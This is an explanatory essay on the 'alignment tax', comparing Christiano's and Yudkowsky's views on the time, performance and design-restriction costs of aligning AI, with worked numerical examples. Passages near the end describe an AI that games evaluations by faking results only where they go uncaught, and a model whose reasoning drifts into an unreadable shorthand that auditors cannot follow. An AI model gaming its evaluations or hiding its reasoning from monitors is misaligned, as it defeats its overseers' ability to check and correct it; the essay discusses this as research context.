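# Time costs, performance costs and design-restriction costs in the alignment tax debate

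## What an alignment tax is and the three ways of paying it

Aligning an AI system means making it do what its operators intend. An alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned system compared with the best unaligned system the same developer could have built. People who write about the subject usually count more than money. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum for essays on AI and rationality, lists developer time, extra compute (the processing power used to train and run a model) and lost performance. The size of the tax matters because AI developers compete. A developer gives up little by building an aligned system that is nearly as capable as an unaligned one and ready nearly as soon. But if the aligned system is much less capable or takes much longer to build, a careful developer may lose to a careless one or stop being careful.

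The wiki entry describes two extremes. In the "No Tax" case, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. In the "Max Tax" case, alignment removes all of the performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and no system at all. Real cases presumably fall somewhere in between. Both extremes are defined only by performance, but alignment can also take time. An aligned system could match an unaligned one on every test and still arrive two years later, and that delay would be a tax for a developer whose rivals are six months behind.

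### Origin of the term

The earliest use of *alignment tax* that Wiktionary records is from "Current work in AI alignment", a talk the researcher Paul Christiano gave for the EA Global conference in San Francisco. Wiktionary dates it to 29 August 2019. Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, described a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent or intelligent. He called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

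Christiano and Yudkowsky are on different sides of a long argument about how large the alignment tax would be. According to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in September 2026, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) and founded the Alignment Research Center. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose president is Nate Soares. Both sides think that advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong. Christiano thought that researchers could plausibly find alignment methods with a small tax relative to the best unaligned system, even for AI built with known techniques such as deep learning. The MIRI researchers thought that an aligned project would take much longer, and so would have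 to start well ahead of careless rivals.

Christiano was optimistic about the cost of a good alignment method, which is a separate question from whether anyone finds one in time. He never held that alignment would take care of itself. In *Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, he guessed at a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

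He also distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax, according to *alignment tax*, an entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main forum. One is to pay it, which can mean persuading a single developer to do so or coordinating a group of developers to pay it together. The other is to reduce it. Researchers can advance the algorithms that are already easy to align, so that these mature before the rest, or look for aligned versions of the algorithms that developers already use, with a tax low enough that developers would choose them.

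These remedies suit different costs. An agreement among rivals most obviously helps with delay, since no one falls behind if everyone waits. Developing an aligned version of an existing algorithm mainly preserves performance. Advancing the algorithms that can be aligned reduces how much developers lose by ruling out the others.

The tax had no settled unit from the start. Christiano described it in 2019 as a gap in competence, whereas Yudkowsky had written about a gap in time. Yudkowsky's February 2017 page on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles, is titled "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth). The EA Forum entry lists that page as further reading, but Christiano may have had some other remark of Yudkowsky's in mind.

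Recent papers are no more uniform. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax by a formula:

Δ = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here θ_pre stands for the model's parameters after pre-training on a broad body of text, θ_safe for its parameters after safety training, and Φ for its score on a set of general tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise uses "safety tax" for the general performance a model loses when developers fine-tune it on safety data. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which concerns a race to AGI, instead describes the tax as the added computation and time that slow development. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) uses the term for technical, financial and procedural burdens, and suggests "alignment subsidy" for when alignment improves a system.

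A low tax in one of these senses is no evidence of a low tax in another. For example, the formula doesn't include time, so two weeks of safety work and two years of it give the same Δ if the final scores are the same.

### The unaligned baseline

Any such cost is a difference between the aligned system and an unaligned baseline, which is another system, real or imagined. Choosing a different baseline can turn a cost into a benefit.

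A common baseline is the pretrained model, which predicts text and hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. The formula above uses it, as does Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which he posted to his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, on 19 December 2022. This baseline is convenient because developers have to build the model anyway, but weak because a raw model makes a poor product. As Leike points out, it isn't geared toward helping the user. On average, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's language model trained on human feedback, to those from the raw 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

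Measured that way, the tax was well below zero. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues more generally that the wiki is wrong to treat "No Tax" as the best case, since alignment can leave a system better than it was. But a tax that is negative against the raw model could be positive against a model with all of InstructGPT's training in helpfulness and none of its content restrictions. Leike concedes that the preference figures leave out such restrictions, and that they may add to the tax, for instance when a model refuses a legitimate request.

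The second comparison is the relevant one for questions about competition, because a rival that cares nothing for alignment will still train its model to be useful. The proper baseline is therefore the best unaligned system that the developer could have built with the same resources. Developers seldom build that system just for comparison, and much of the evidence on the tax relies on a substitute.

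### Three costs, and what each holds fixed

One can keep the costs apart by asking what stays the same in the comparison and what moves.

The **time cost** is the delay T_A(c) − T_U(c), where T_U(c) and T_A(c) are the dates when the unaligned and aligned systems reach capability c, given the same ideas and compute. More staff will shorten some of this delay, but not the steps that must be done in order, as when a team needs the result of one test to design the next.

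The **performance cost** is the capability gap between the unaligned and aligned systems on the same date and with the same compute. If their capabilities on date t are C_U(t) and C_A(t), the cost is C_U(t) − C_A(t). One can also express it as the extra compute the aligned system would need to close the gap.

**Design-restriction cost.** Some architectures, training methods or uses may be impossible to make safe, and a developer may rule them out. Compare the best permitted design with the best design of any kind. Writing V(d) for the value of a design d, the cost is

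R = (highest V among all designs) − (highest V among permitted designs)

V could stand for capability on a given date or for how early a design reaches a given capability, so a design restriction often looks like a performance cost or a time cost.

A hypothetical example shows how one safety requirement can lead to any of the three kinds of alignment tax. A developer plans to finish a programming model on 1 March. With its compute budget and the strongest training method it knows, it expects the model to score 80 out of 100 on a benchmark. That is the unaligned baseline. But the method rewards the model only for correct final answers, and the model drifts into reasoning in a shorthand that nobody can read. The developer then decides that auditors must be able to follow the model's reasoning before the model may work on any customer's code.

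Suppose the developer accepts a delay and keeps both the training method and the target score of 80. After training, a team builds a tool that translates the shorthand into English, tests it on tasks where the team already knows what the model did, repairs it and tests it again. The team needs four rounds, each of which takes a month and depends on the one before. The model comes out on 1 July with a score of 80. The time cost is four months, and the performance cost on the benchmark is zero.

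The developer could instead accept a lower benchmark score. It keeps the March release date and the compute budget, but adds a second reward during training for reasoning that people can read. Some of the training that would have improved the model's programming now goes toward making its reasoning readable. The model comes out on time and scores 74, a performance cost of six points.

The third possibility is a ban. Before the project begins, the developer rules out every training method that lets the shorthand develop and picks the best remaining one. On 1 March the permitted method gives 77, so the restriction costs three points as of that date. If the team could reach 80 by working on the permitted method until mid-April, one could equally describe the cost as six weeks.

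Someone who compared only benchmark scores would report no tax on the July model, and someone who compared only dates would report none on the model that scored 74, even though both had measured correctly.

Months and benchmark points can be converted into each other to some extent. If the field gains two points a month, the best unaligned system stands at 88 by July, and the model that lost nothing on the benchmark enters the market eight points behind. Converting points into months is less reliable. The developer with the 74-point model might wait three months for general progress to add the missing six points, but that would mean using new ideas, and the definition of time cost holds ideas fixed. If the developer's method has reached its ceiling, more time without new ideas won't improve the model.

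### Kokotajlo's and Leike's categories

Two writers had already divided the tax into kinds. Kokotajlo (2020) wrote *Three kinds of competitiveness* for the research group AI Impacts and wanted terms for comparing scenarios of how aligned and unaligned AI might compete. Leike's list came two years later. In a note added to the LessWrong copy of his post, Kokotajlo said that Leike had independently reached a very similar taxonomy and that he somewhat preferred Leike's.

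| Kind of cost | Kokotajlo, 2020 | Leike, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date competitiveness: whether developers can create the system sooner than its competitors, or not much later | Time-to-deployment tax: wall-clock time from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one |
| Performance | Performance competitiveness: how well the system does the relevant tasks beside competing systems | Performance tax: loss of performance against an unaligned baseline |
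| Money and labour | Cost competitiveness: what the system costs to build, to operate, or both, beside its competitors | Development tax: researcher time, compute, payment for human feedback and similar expenses |
| Forgone designs | No category | No category |

The rows match less closely than the table suggests, because Kokotajlo compares a system with its rivals, while Leike compares it with what it would have been without alignment. For the invented developer with the four-month delay, the tax is four months however far ahead it began. But it would remain date-competitive if it began six months ahead of the next developer, and not if it began only two months ahead.

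Leike also starts counting only once a pretrained model exists. His measure covers collecting prompts and demonstrations, fine-tuning, collecting comparisons between answers, training a reward model, reinforcement learning and human evaluation. By his account, these steps took about nine months for GPT-3, and by the end of 2022 OpenAI could get a pretty good model in three, largely by reusing data and code. He warned against extrapolating from that, because the same techniques will at some point stop working on more capable models. Under his definition, a project that spent two years looking for a safer architecture before training anything would have no time-to-deployment tax for those two years. They would count in full under Kokotajlo's date competitiveness and under time cost as defined above. The difference matters to anyone who suspects that alignment slows a project from the start.

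Both schemes put money and labour in a separate row, and it makes sense to keep them separate as development cost. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He thought that most of this cost did not depend on the model's size, and that a similar improvement to a model ten times larger would have taken about the same effort. But he said developers probably spend more on aligning larger models in practice, because a model that costs more to build justifies a bigger alignment team.

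The effect of such spending on the product depends on where the resources come from. If the hypothetical developer uses new money to hire thirty auditors who work in parallel with everyone else, the model ships on the same day with the same score, and the only change is that the developer spends more money. Taking compute out of a fixed training budget lowers the score, and moving engineers off the main project may delay the release.

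A commenter under *Three Kinds of Competitiveness* observed that a developer can sustain a high cost of building a system more easily than a high cost of running it. The commenter's example was a method that still needs human feedback long after deployment. Such a running cost is close to a performance cost, because users pay more for each unit of useful work.

Some readers of Kokotajlo's post wanted fewer categories. One, whom Kokotajlo addresses as Paul and who is almost certainly Christiano, preferred a single figure, "competitive with X% overhead", because he thought people can usually trade performance against cost. Another combined cost and date under the name "training competitiveness". In reply to this second proposal, Kokotajlo made the better argument for keeping time separate. He wrote that some alignment schemes are already fairly well worked out but would need enormous amounts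 of compute, while others are vague and would need a lot of adjustment and cautious testing but not much compute. A scheme can therefore need little time and a lot of compute, or the reverse, and a single overhead figure doesn't show which.

### Why a restriction needs its own name

Leike and Kokotajlo both account for forgone designs, but Leike counts them as a performance cost and Kokotajlo as a time cost. DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, launched with conservative safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Leike calls this a performance tax because the model did worse at those uses than it could have done. Kokotajlo treats the choice of technology as a question of timing. He suspects that the case for aligning AI built with known techniques rests on the possibility that no other kind could arrive in time. He applies the same reasoning to an old proposal to develop uploads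 (software copies of human minds) before any other advanced AI, noting the classic criticism that AI modelled loosely on the brain would probably come first.

It is reasonable to count a design restriction as a performance or time cost, because it nearly always reaches users as a weaker or later system. Adding the restriction to the resulting performance cost would count the same loss twice. Design-restriction costs still have a separate name because their size depends on how valuable the banned design turns out to be, which is outside the developer's own project.

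The ban on unreadable reasoning lowered the score by three points in March, but that gap could change even if the developer does nothing differently. If other laboratories learn over the next year to get much more out of the banned method, it might score 95 at the following year's budget while the permitted method scores 83, a gap of twelve points. If the banned method stalls, both might score 83, and the ban would make no difference. In March the developer had no way of knowing which would happen, and if nobody else uses the banned method it may never find out. It can measure a delay with a calendar, and a drop in performance by testing two models that it has. To measure how much a ban lowers performance, somebody has to build a good version of the banned system.

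Permitted designs are a subset of all designs, so the best permitted design can equal the best overall but cannot beat it. R is therefore never negative, even when alignment training improves a raw model. It is zero when the best design is also a safe one, which is what researchers hope for when they advance the algorithms that are easiest to align. The broader the ban, the higher R can rise. A developer who gives up one way of training a neural network usually has close substitutes, but one who gave up deep learning altogether in 2026 would have very few and would lose most of what AI can now do.

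## What the low-tax side promised

Christiano wanted alignment methods that would not require developers to rule out any designs. In a February 2017 essay, he wrote that such methods should be secure, competitive and scalable. Competitiveness is the requirement that concerns the tax. He pointed out that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, so the question is how much a developer has to sacrifice. Ideally, the developer would sacrifice nothing, and the aligned system would be as efficient and capable as the best AI that could be built by any means.

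He then spelled out what this would require. A developer shouldn't need extra engineering for each field in which it uses the system, or much more data or computation. Nor should alignment force it to use particular techniques or limit its choices in other ways. The extra engineering would be a development cost, the extra computation would be mostly a performance cost, and the limits on techniques would be design restrictions. Christiano's account of competitiveness doesn't discuss how long a careful developer might have to wait, though one could take "the best AI that we could build" to imply a date, since the best AI improves every year.

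### A falling share of the budget

The essay also contains a more precise test. Christiano would count an alignment strategy as a success if its additional costs were sublinear, meaning that the share of resources spent on alignment research and run-time overhead falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. (Run-time overhead is the extra computation an aligned system uses whenever it runs.) If a project's total budget B stands in for the power of its system, and A(B) is the part that goes on alignment, the test is

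A(B) / B → 0 as B grows

Suppose two alignment methods each cost $20 million on a $100 million project. The first always takes 20% of the budget. The second's cost grows as the square root of the budget, so A = 2√B, where A is the alignment cost and B is the budget, both in millions of dollars.

| Total budget | Cost at a constant 20% | Cost growing as the square root | Share under the square root |
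|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $20 million | $20 million | 20% |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $200 million | 2% |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | $2 billion | 0.2% |

The square root passes Christiano's test, unlike the constant share, although both methods cost the same on the smallest project in the table. A smaller project would pay more under the square root than under the constant share. If its budget were $25 million, it would need to spend $10 million, or 40%, on alignment. A method can therefore pass the test and still be expensive for the first developers who use it.

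The test also has no requirement for how fast the share must fall. A method whose cost grows as B to the power of 0.9 passes, even though the budget has to grow a thousandfold before the share drops from 20% to 10%. A method with a fixed cost plus 5% of the budget fails, because its share never gets below 5%.

Iterated amplification, Christiano's own proposal, shows where such costs might come from. A person trains an AI system with the help of several copies of the current version, which together judge what the next, slightly more capable version does. Suppose twenty copies judge each action they check, and each uses as much computation as the action itself did. Checking every action would multiply the computation by 21, while checking one in a hundred would add 20% and one in ten thousand would add 0.2%. Whether the scheme could pass the test would then depend on whether developers could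 safely check a smaller fraction of actions as systems become more powerful, which nobody has established. It is also an open question whether a team of aligned copies stays aligned and judges better than its members do alone.

In December 2021, Christiano told Daniel Filan, host of the alignment podcast AXRP, that the cost of a given AI system halves in something like a year, which allows a rough conversion of these shares into time. At that rate, a developer that diverts 20% of its budget to alignment is about four months behind an otherwise identical rival that diverts nothing (log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32 years), and one that diverts 2% is about eleven days behind. A developer with a six-month lead might therefore be able to divert even the constant share that fails the test and stay ahead.

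But this conversion assumes that alignment requires only money. A method that takes 2% of the budget might also need a year of experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. Christiano's test would include the staff and computers used in those experiments, but not the year-long delay to everything else.

### Why he wanted no bans

Christiano's first reason for insisting on competitiveness was that it keeps researchers from fooling themselves. If an alignment proposal tells developers not to use some technique, it clearly isn't competitive in general, but it is much harder to tell how uncompetitive it is, because that depends on how useful the technique will become. Researchers who like the proposal will be tempted to assume the loss will be small, and he thought it very easy to be too optimistic about such things. Researchers who look only for methods that don't rule out any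 technique never have to make that guess.

This is good advice about research, but it isn't evidence that banning a technique gives up much, since the technique may turn out not to work.

He also worried that no developer could safely adopt an uncompetitive method on its own, because the most efficient systems would then come from whoever accepted the largest risk of catastrophe. Governments could require everyone to use the method, but he called enforcing such rules at home a huge headache, and a country that held back its own AI industry might be overtaken by a less careful one. He expected society to be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency, but he wanted researchers to make it as small as possible because a larger loss would make agreement harder.

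Paul Christiano tried to avoid bans by letting other people decide how to build AI and then looking for an aligned version of whatever they built. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded on 13 August 2019, he said that people might use many different algorithms and that "the game is understanding how to align those algorithms". He concentrated on machine learning that searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that works well in practice, because he thought this kind of learning would probably be part of powerful AI.

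If this works, the design-restriction cost R is close to zero, because the best design gets an aligned version that is about equally good. The aligned version might still need more computation, and somebody has to find it before anyone can use it.

Researchers may also have to repeat part of the work when a new technique takes over. In 2018 Christiano said he would have been fairly happy with a world in which alignment researchers worked out how to align expert systems, which reason from a large set of rules and facts, and moved on to the next technique fifteen years later. He expected many of the problems to be the same. But a new technique that arrives suddenly could leave developers waiting for its aligned version, even if that version had no performance cost.

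The strategy keeps R near zero only if researchers can make the winning technique safe. If they concluded that the present kind of machine learning could not be made safe, Christiano thought they might have to ask the whole field to change direction, which would be the most severe kind of design restriction.

He was no keener on restricting what AI is used for. He expected the first developers of very powerful AI to have rivals with systems almost as good, so the developers would have little room to limit their AI to tasks that were easy to make safe. Their alignment methods would have to work for whatever people wanted AI to do.

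### Research that has to come first

In November 2016, three months before the essay on competitiveness, Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, which developers would build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of it at more than 10%. He thought that was enough to make it a priority, partly because it was the kind of AGI most likely to arrive soon.

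One of his main arguments was that researchers could start straight away. Most alignment proposals depended only weakly on details such as the model's exact architecture, so it made little sense to wait until those details were known. Even if every architecture needed its own alignment method, researchers could work on the method for the most likely architecture. He estimated that knowing the right architecture in advance would speed them up by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely one. If p were a quarter, their work would go at most four times faster.

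This argument matters for the tax because Christiano acknowledged in the same essay that much work remained. He described the existing proposals as "research projects with an unpredictable and potentially long timetable". Nobody could yet write code to implement them, and researchers would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run.

He also considered what would happen if prosaic AGI arrived the next day. Careful developers could agree to use only systems weak enough to control. But anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and if the systems were very powerful, a few defectors might quickly overtake everyone else. The danger would last until researchers finished one of the existing projects, or thought of a new one and completed it. He thought the world would probably be all right, but that the chance of a really bad outcome would be unreasonably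 high.

That wait is a time cost, and it can be very long even if the eventual method is cheap to use. Suppose the research takes r years and begins s years before developers are able to build unaligned AGI. The aligned system is then late by

max(0, r − s) years

If a project takes twelve years and researchers start it fifteen years before unaligned AGI becomes possible, it causes no delay. If they start only eight years before, they still have four years of work left at that point. Christiano thought that having the AI in front of them might make researchers several times more efficient. If it made them three times as fast, the four years would become sixteen months. The method and its performance cost are the same in all three cases, and only the delay differs.

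He told Filan that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour essentially obsolete. Sixteen months could be a large part of that period, and a four-year wait that began early in it might last until its end.

The low-tax thesis therefore assumes that most of the research will be finished before developers are racing to build the systems that need it. Christiano was open about this, and it was a large part of his case for starting early. But a reader who knows only his standard of competitiveness could easily miss the assumption, because the standard describes a method that already exists.

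Christiano came closest to asking for a low time cost when he demanded that methods be scalable, meaning that they keep working as the underlying AI becomes much more powerful. Without a scalable method, researchers have to repeatedly repair or replace the ones they have. Christiano accepted that this might be tolerable if the repairs took little effort compared with the work on making AI more capable, but he thought it easy to be too optimistic about that as well. He was especially worried about a period in which AI systems did much of the AI research and capabilities changed very fast. Each repair would then delay a careful developer at the time when a short delay would matter most.

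By his own account, researchers had not finished in time for the systems of the early 2020s. In the Filan interview he said it wasn't clear to him that anyone had a long-term strategy for developing aligned AI. The plans he knew of had gaps that people hoped to fill through experience with better systems. His August 2026 guess still leaves a substantial chance that existing methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman, and that developers will have to wait for new ones or go ahead without them.

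### The goal and the forecast

Researchers can look for a method that would make the tax low without believing that it will be low. In his 2017 essay, Christiano describes what researchers should aim for and says that the requirements are very demanding and may turn out to be infeasible. He gives his view of the odds in his interviews rather than in the essay.

In 2018 he thought it somewhat more likely than not that researchers could make systems like those of the time safe. A year later he told AI Impacts that there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving the problem on paper in advance, with "no additional engineering effort required". In that case the tax would be practically zero once the research was done. The other cases, up to two-thirds of the total, could range from a small overhead to no workable method at all. He also warned that his numbers were made up and that he would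 give different ones if asked again.

His optimism came partly from experience with other problems. He told AI Impacts that many randomly chosen algorithmic problems are impossible, many of the possible ones take a year of effort, and many of the rest take ten or a hundred years. So a few failed attempts at alignment didn't persuade him that it was extremely hard. This reasoning gives some support to the claim that a good method exists, but much less to any claim about when it will be found. A problem that takes ten years counts as fairly easy on this scale, and a developer with a rival six months behind cannot wait that long.

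One also cannot infer his forecast of the tax from his estimate of the overall danger. In 2019 he guessed that failures of alignment made the future about 10% worse in expectation, and in 2021 he said 10–20%. These figures, which are low at least compared with MIRI's, partly reflected other ways things might go well, so someone could accept them and still expect a high tax. For example, there might be no serious alignment problem, or people might decline to build AI that they knew to be dangerous.

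### Whether the standard is too demanding

Christiano insisted on methods with almost no cost, even though such methods might not exist. He argued that it is very hard to say in advance what is impossible. He hadn't seen any fundamental obstacle, and until he did, he thought there was a significant chance that researchers could meet his requirements or would have to weaken them only slightly. If there was an obstacle, he thought researchers should want to understand it, because that would improve their later work and give people time to prepare for a world without a fully satisfying method.

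A commenter on the 2017 essay thought this reply was too hopeful about what researchers would learn. Researchers might spend years trying to make a system provably robust without succeeding or finding out why they couldn't. Meanwhile, ordinary systems might turn out to be robust enough in practice, which would make most of that work useless.

The commenter has a point, particularly if time is the scarce resource. Christiano's reply works best when failure is informative, and research often fails without showing why. But he told AI Impacts that learning that no perfectly scalable method exists wouldn't necessarily be that damaging, because a method might still work almost all the time. He would then want to know how large the remaining gap was. That is a sensible way to use the standard, but it requires estimating the alignment tax of an imperfect method, which the standard was meant to avoid.

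### Could the tax be negative?

Christiano asked for aligned systems that were as good as the best alternative. Others go further. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, for example, claims that alignment can make a system more useful. Leike's figures for InstructGPT support this claim, but only when it is compared with a raw model.

The claim is plausible for the kinds of misalignment that users notice. A system that misunderstands its instructions is a worse product, and a developer who fixes this will sell more of it. Christiano similarly said in 2018 that robots were getting good enough that the difficulty of telling them what to do was starting to limit their usefulness. He was happy for people to call this part of alignment just doing AI well.

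But a system can be useful without being aligned in the sense that worried him. He asked Filan to imagine an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. Such an employee may do a lot of valuable work and occasionally fake some numbers. If the employer catches the fraud a week later, it can start judging performance over a month, and the employee will stop cheating in ways that come to light within a month. The work gets better, though the employee still cares only about the reviews. Christiano feared that AI developers would do the same, lengthening the evaluation period after each failure and never dealing with the underlying motive.

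The developer in this story has a commercial reason to make all those repairs. It has much less reason to pay for the remaining work, which guards against a failure that reviewers have not yet caught and customers have never seen. The tax can therefore be negative for the repairs and still be positive for the rest.

A careless rival would also make the profitable repairs, so the unaligned baseline already includes any that don't depend on the remaining safety work. The tax would be negative against that baseline only if the safety work itself made the system more useful. The careless rival would then have to build an aligned system to keep up.

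## What the safe-lead side claimed

In Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky compared two projects. The careful project builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but taking enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. The careless project takes every possible shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence. Both have similar computing power and the same ideas about how to make AI capable. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project will ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time than the careless one, or two years more, whichever is less.

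If the careless project takes T years, the careful one therefore takes at least

T + min(0.5 × T, 2) years

| Careless project | Half of that time | Minimum delay | Careful project takes at least | Delay as a share of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months | 50% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 12 years | 20% |

The two minimum delays are equal when the careless project takes four years. For longer projects, the proposition requires a delay that is a smaller share of the project's length. If a careless team took ten years and a careful team took twelve and a half, the result would support Yudkowsky's proposition, although the careful team needed only 25% longer. He sets no upper limit, so a delay of thirty years would also support it.

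He also doesn't specify when to start counting a project's time. For a developer three years into a four-year careless project, the minimum delay is two years if the whole project counts, but six months if only the remaining year does.

The careful project in this comparison may fail almost three times out of four, so a team that wanted a 90% chance of success would presumably take longer. But the careless project is more careless than most real companies, so the delay relative to a real competitor could be shorter.

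The delay isn't purely a time cost, because the two projects end with different capabilities. Yudkowsky wanted the careful project to build only a limited system that could stop others from building a dangerous one. If the careful project had to match the careless project's superintelligence, it would take even longer.

### The argument from other engineering

Yudkowsky was writing for people who accepted that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goals but doubted that giving it the right ones would add much development time. He thought alignment could be easy in theory and still cause a long delay, because strict requirements slow down most engineering projects.

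He lists six such requirements: safety of any kind, good behaviour in new situations that nobody can test in advance, good behaviour under strong forces, avoiding a single catastrophic failure, withstanding strong optimisation that drives a system into unusual states, and meeting complicated wishes in detail. To the best of his knowledge, a strong version of any one requirement normally adds at least 50% to development time compared with a minimal version. He adds in an aside that a project with two or more would need extraordinary luck to avoid the extra time. An aligned AGI would have to meet nearly all six.

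His examples are less convincing than this reasoning, because few of them measure time. He mentions that NASA wrote almost entirely bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line, but that figure measures money. Time is unlikely to have grown in the same proportion, because a program that took a careless team one year would then have taken NASA a century.

Developing and checking the Space Shuttle's flight software cost about $100 million a year, according to a National Academies review, and $3.2 million of that paid for independent verification. The primary flight software had about 420,000 lines, according to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), so the work cost roughly $240 per line per year. In a blog post, John D. Cook repeats a rumour of $1,500 per line, which spending at that rate would reach in a little over six years. These figures don't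 show how much sooner NASA could have finished a less reliable version.

A tutorial from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana, shows how a project's effort can grow much more than its duration. It uses COCOMO II, a standard model for estimating the cost of software projects. Raising the required reliability of one module from normal to very high increases the estimated effort from 48.6 person-months to 61.6, or by about a quarter, and the estimated staff from 3 people to 3.7. Dividing effort by staff gives about sixteen months for the original plan and about seventeen for the more reliable one, so nearly all of the extra effort comes from extra people.

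This example probably understates the delay Yudkowsky had in mind, because it starts from normal reliability rather than the bare minimum and concerns ordinary software, which engineers already know how to make reliable. Still, it shows that a 50% increase in effort need not cause a 50% delay.

OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, is closer to the example Yudkowsky needs. He estimates that its developers probably spent a lot more than 50% extra time approving each unit of functionality, but notes that they also kept the code smaller than that of larger Linux projects. A team that takes twice as long over each function but writes half as many finishes at the same time with a more limited product. Part of OpenBSD's security therefore came from a design restriction.

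Cryptography is probably the best of his comparisons, although he describes it only as a difference in effort. An amateur can write an encryption system in a weekend and believe it is secure. Testing that belief requires other people to try to break the system, and the designer has to fix the flaws they find before the next round. Hiring more attackers makes each round more thorough, but the rounds still have to happen one after another.

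Yudkowsky presents several of his other examples as impressions. He thinks the real safety premium on hospital equipment is "probably still over 50%", and that surgeons probably need at least 50% longer to operate on people than to do equally complex work on large plants whose deaths would be acceptable. He supposes that a nuclear power plant that usually doesn't melt down is harder to build than a coal plant, and wonders whether the Soviet experience would confirm it. He picked these cases himself and didn't look for projects in which strict requirements had added little time or expense. The examples make it plausible that alignment takes longer, but they don't establish the figure of 50%.

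NASA may also have spent more on reliability than it needed to. Cook quotes the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who thought NASA might have been better off with buggy software, since it could have flown more missions and accepted that some would fail. Yudkowsky would reject this approach for AGI because he thinks one failure could kill everyone. Still, Norvig's point makes NASA's budget a poor guide to the minimum cost of safety.

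Yudkowsky also appeals to the history of AI, in which problems have often turned out much harder than they looked. He cites the story that somebody once gave computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project. This history is a reason to expect the careless project to run late too, and the proposition concerns only the difference in development time between the careful and careless projects. He answers that alignment is a separate set of AI problems, which a project doesn't solve just by making its system intelligent, so the careful team can underestimate both sets.

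Yudkowsky's best argument, which doesn't depend on any figure, is an analogy with the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers who didn't know that the Space Shuttle's O-rings would fail would have had to strengthen everything to prevent it. He expects AGI developers to be in the same position, because they won't understand their systems well enough to know which part will nearly fail. He thinks they will have to take many precautions, most of which will turn out to have been unnecessary. The delay could therefore be long even if the fault is small. Its length depends largely on whether tests can find the weak part before it becomes dangerous.

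### Restrictions counted as time

In the abstract, Yudkowsky (2017) attributes the delay to extra code, extra testing and "not being able to do everything the fastest way". The last is a design restriction. His longer list of expected costs also mixes different kinds of cost.

| What Yudkowsky expects the careful project to do | Kind of cost |
|---|---|
| Have people approve major events before the system goes on | Time |
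| Question the AI at length before it acts, while programmers slow it down to examine its thoughts | Time |
| Stop and find the cause of a surprise instead of patching the system until it runs | Time |
| Test more | Time |
| Build monitoring tools, including a separate AI that inspects the main one | Development cost, plus a performance cost if the tools use compute that the main system needs |
| Avoid enormous opaque networks in parts that programmers must be able to understand | Design restriction |
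| Let the AI optimise only small parts of itself that are relatively safe | Design restriction |
| Keep minor goals within one field and give them limited resources | Design restriction |
| Keep the system off rented cloud servers | Design restriction, paid mostly in money |

Human approval slows development and can also limit a system's performance afterwards. Yudkowsky points out that the people in the loop determine how fast the process can go. If they need a minute for each major decision, a system that could make a thousand such decisions a minute will be limited to one a minute.

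Yudkowsky counts the restrictions as time because he is comparing how long two projects take to finish. With self-improvement, he explains, the careful programmers have to do extra work to get abilities that the careless project gets by letting its AI improve itself. How much time this takes depends on how well self-improvement works. If it would save the careless project three months, the careful team may need three extra months. If it would do ten years of engineering in a week, the careful team needs ten years or has to manage without the results. His proposition would still be true in the second case, since it gives only a minimum, but "50% longer" would be very misleading.

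The limit on opaque networks could have an even larger effect. In early 2017 one could imagine an AGI that combined large networks with components people could understand. A team could then build the understandable components more slowly and finish late. But if one enormous network is the only design that works, a team that refuses to use it won't finish at all. A design restriction can be expressed as a delay only if some permitted design eventually works.

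### Discoveries that force a redesign

In July 2017, a few months after the Arbital page, Soares wrote a more concrete list of where the time might go, which he later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* (Soares, 2022). He imagines a group called DeepAI, which has built a powerful general learner mostly from neural networks, end-to-end training and reinforcement learning. The system isn't yet dangerous, but if the group were reckless, it could have the system recursively improving itself within a year. He lists seventeen kinds of discovery that might force the group to stop and redesign, recode or retrain large parts of the system.

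Soares imagines programmers who want an alarm that goes off when the system has a certain class of thought. They find that its thoughts are opaque, or arise from interactions between many scattered parts, so they have to rebuild much of the system before they can attach the alarm, which is a time cost. He also imagines monitors that slow the system intolerably until the programmers rewrite the code. A team that accepted the slowdown would have a performance cost instead.

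Preventing an AI from thinking about a subject can directly damage the system. In Soares's example, programmers forbid an AI to think about deceiving people, and it then can't ask them clarifying questions. The programmers can accept a less useful system, which is a performance cost, or spend time redesigning and retraining it.

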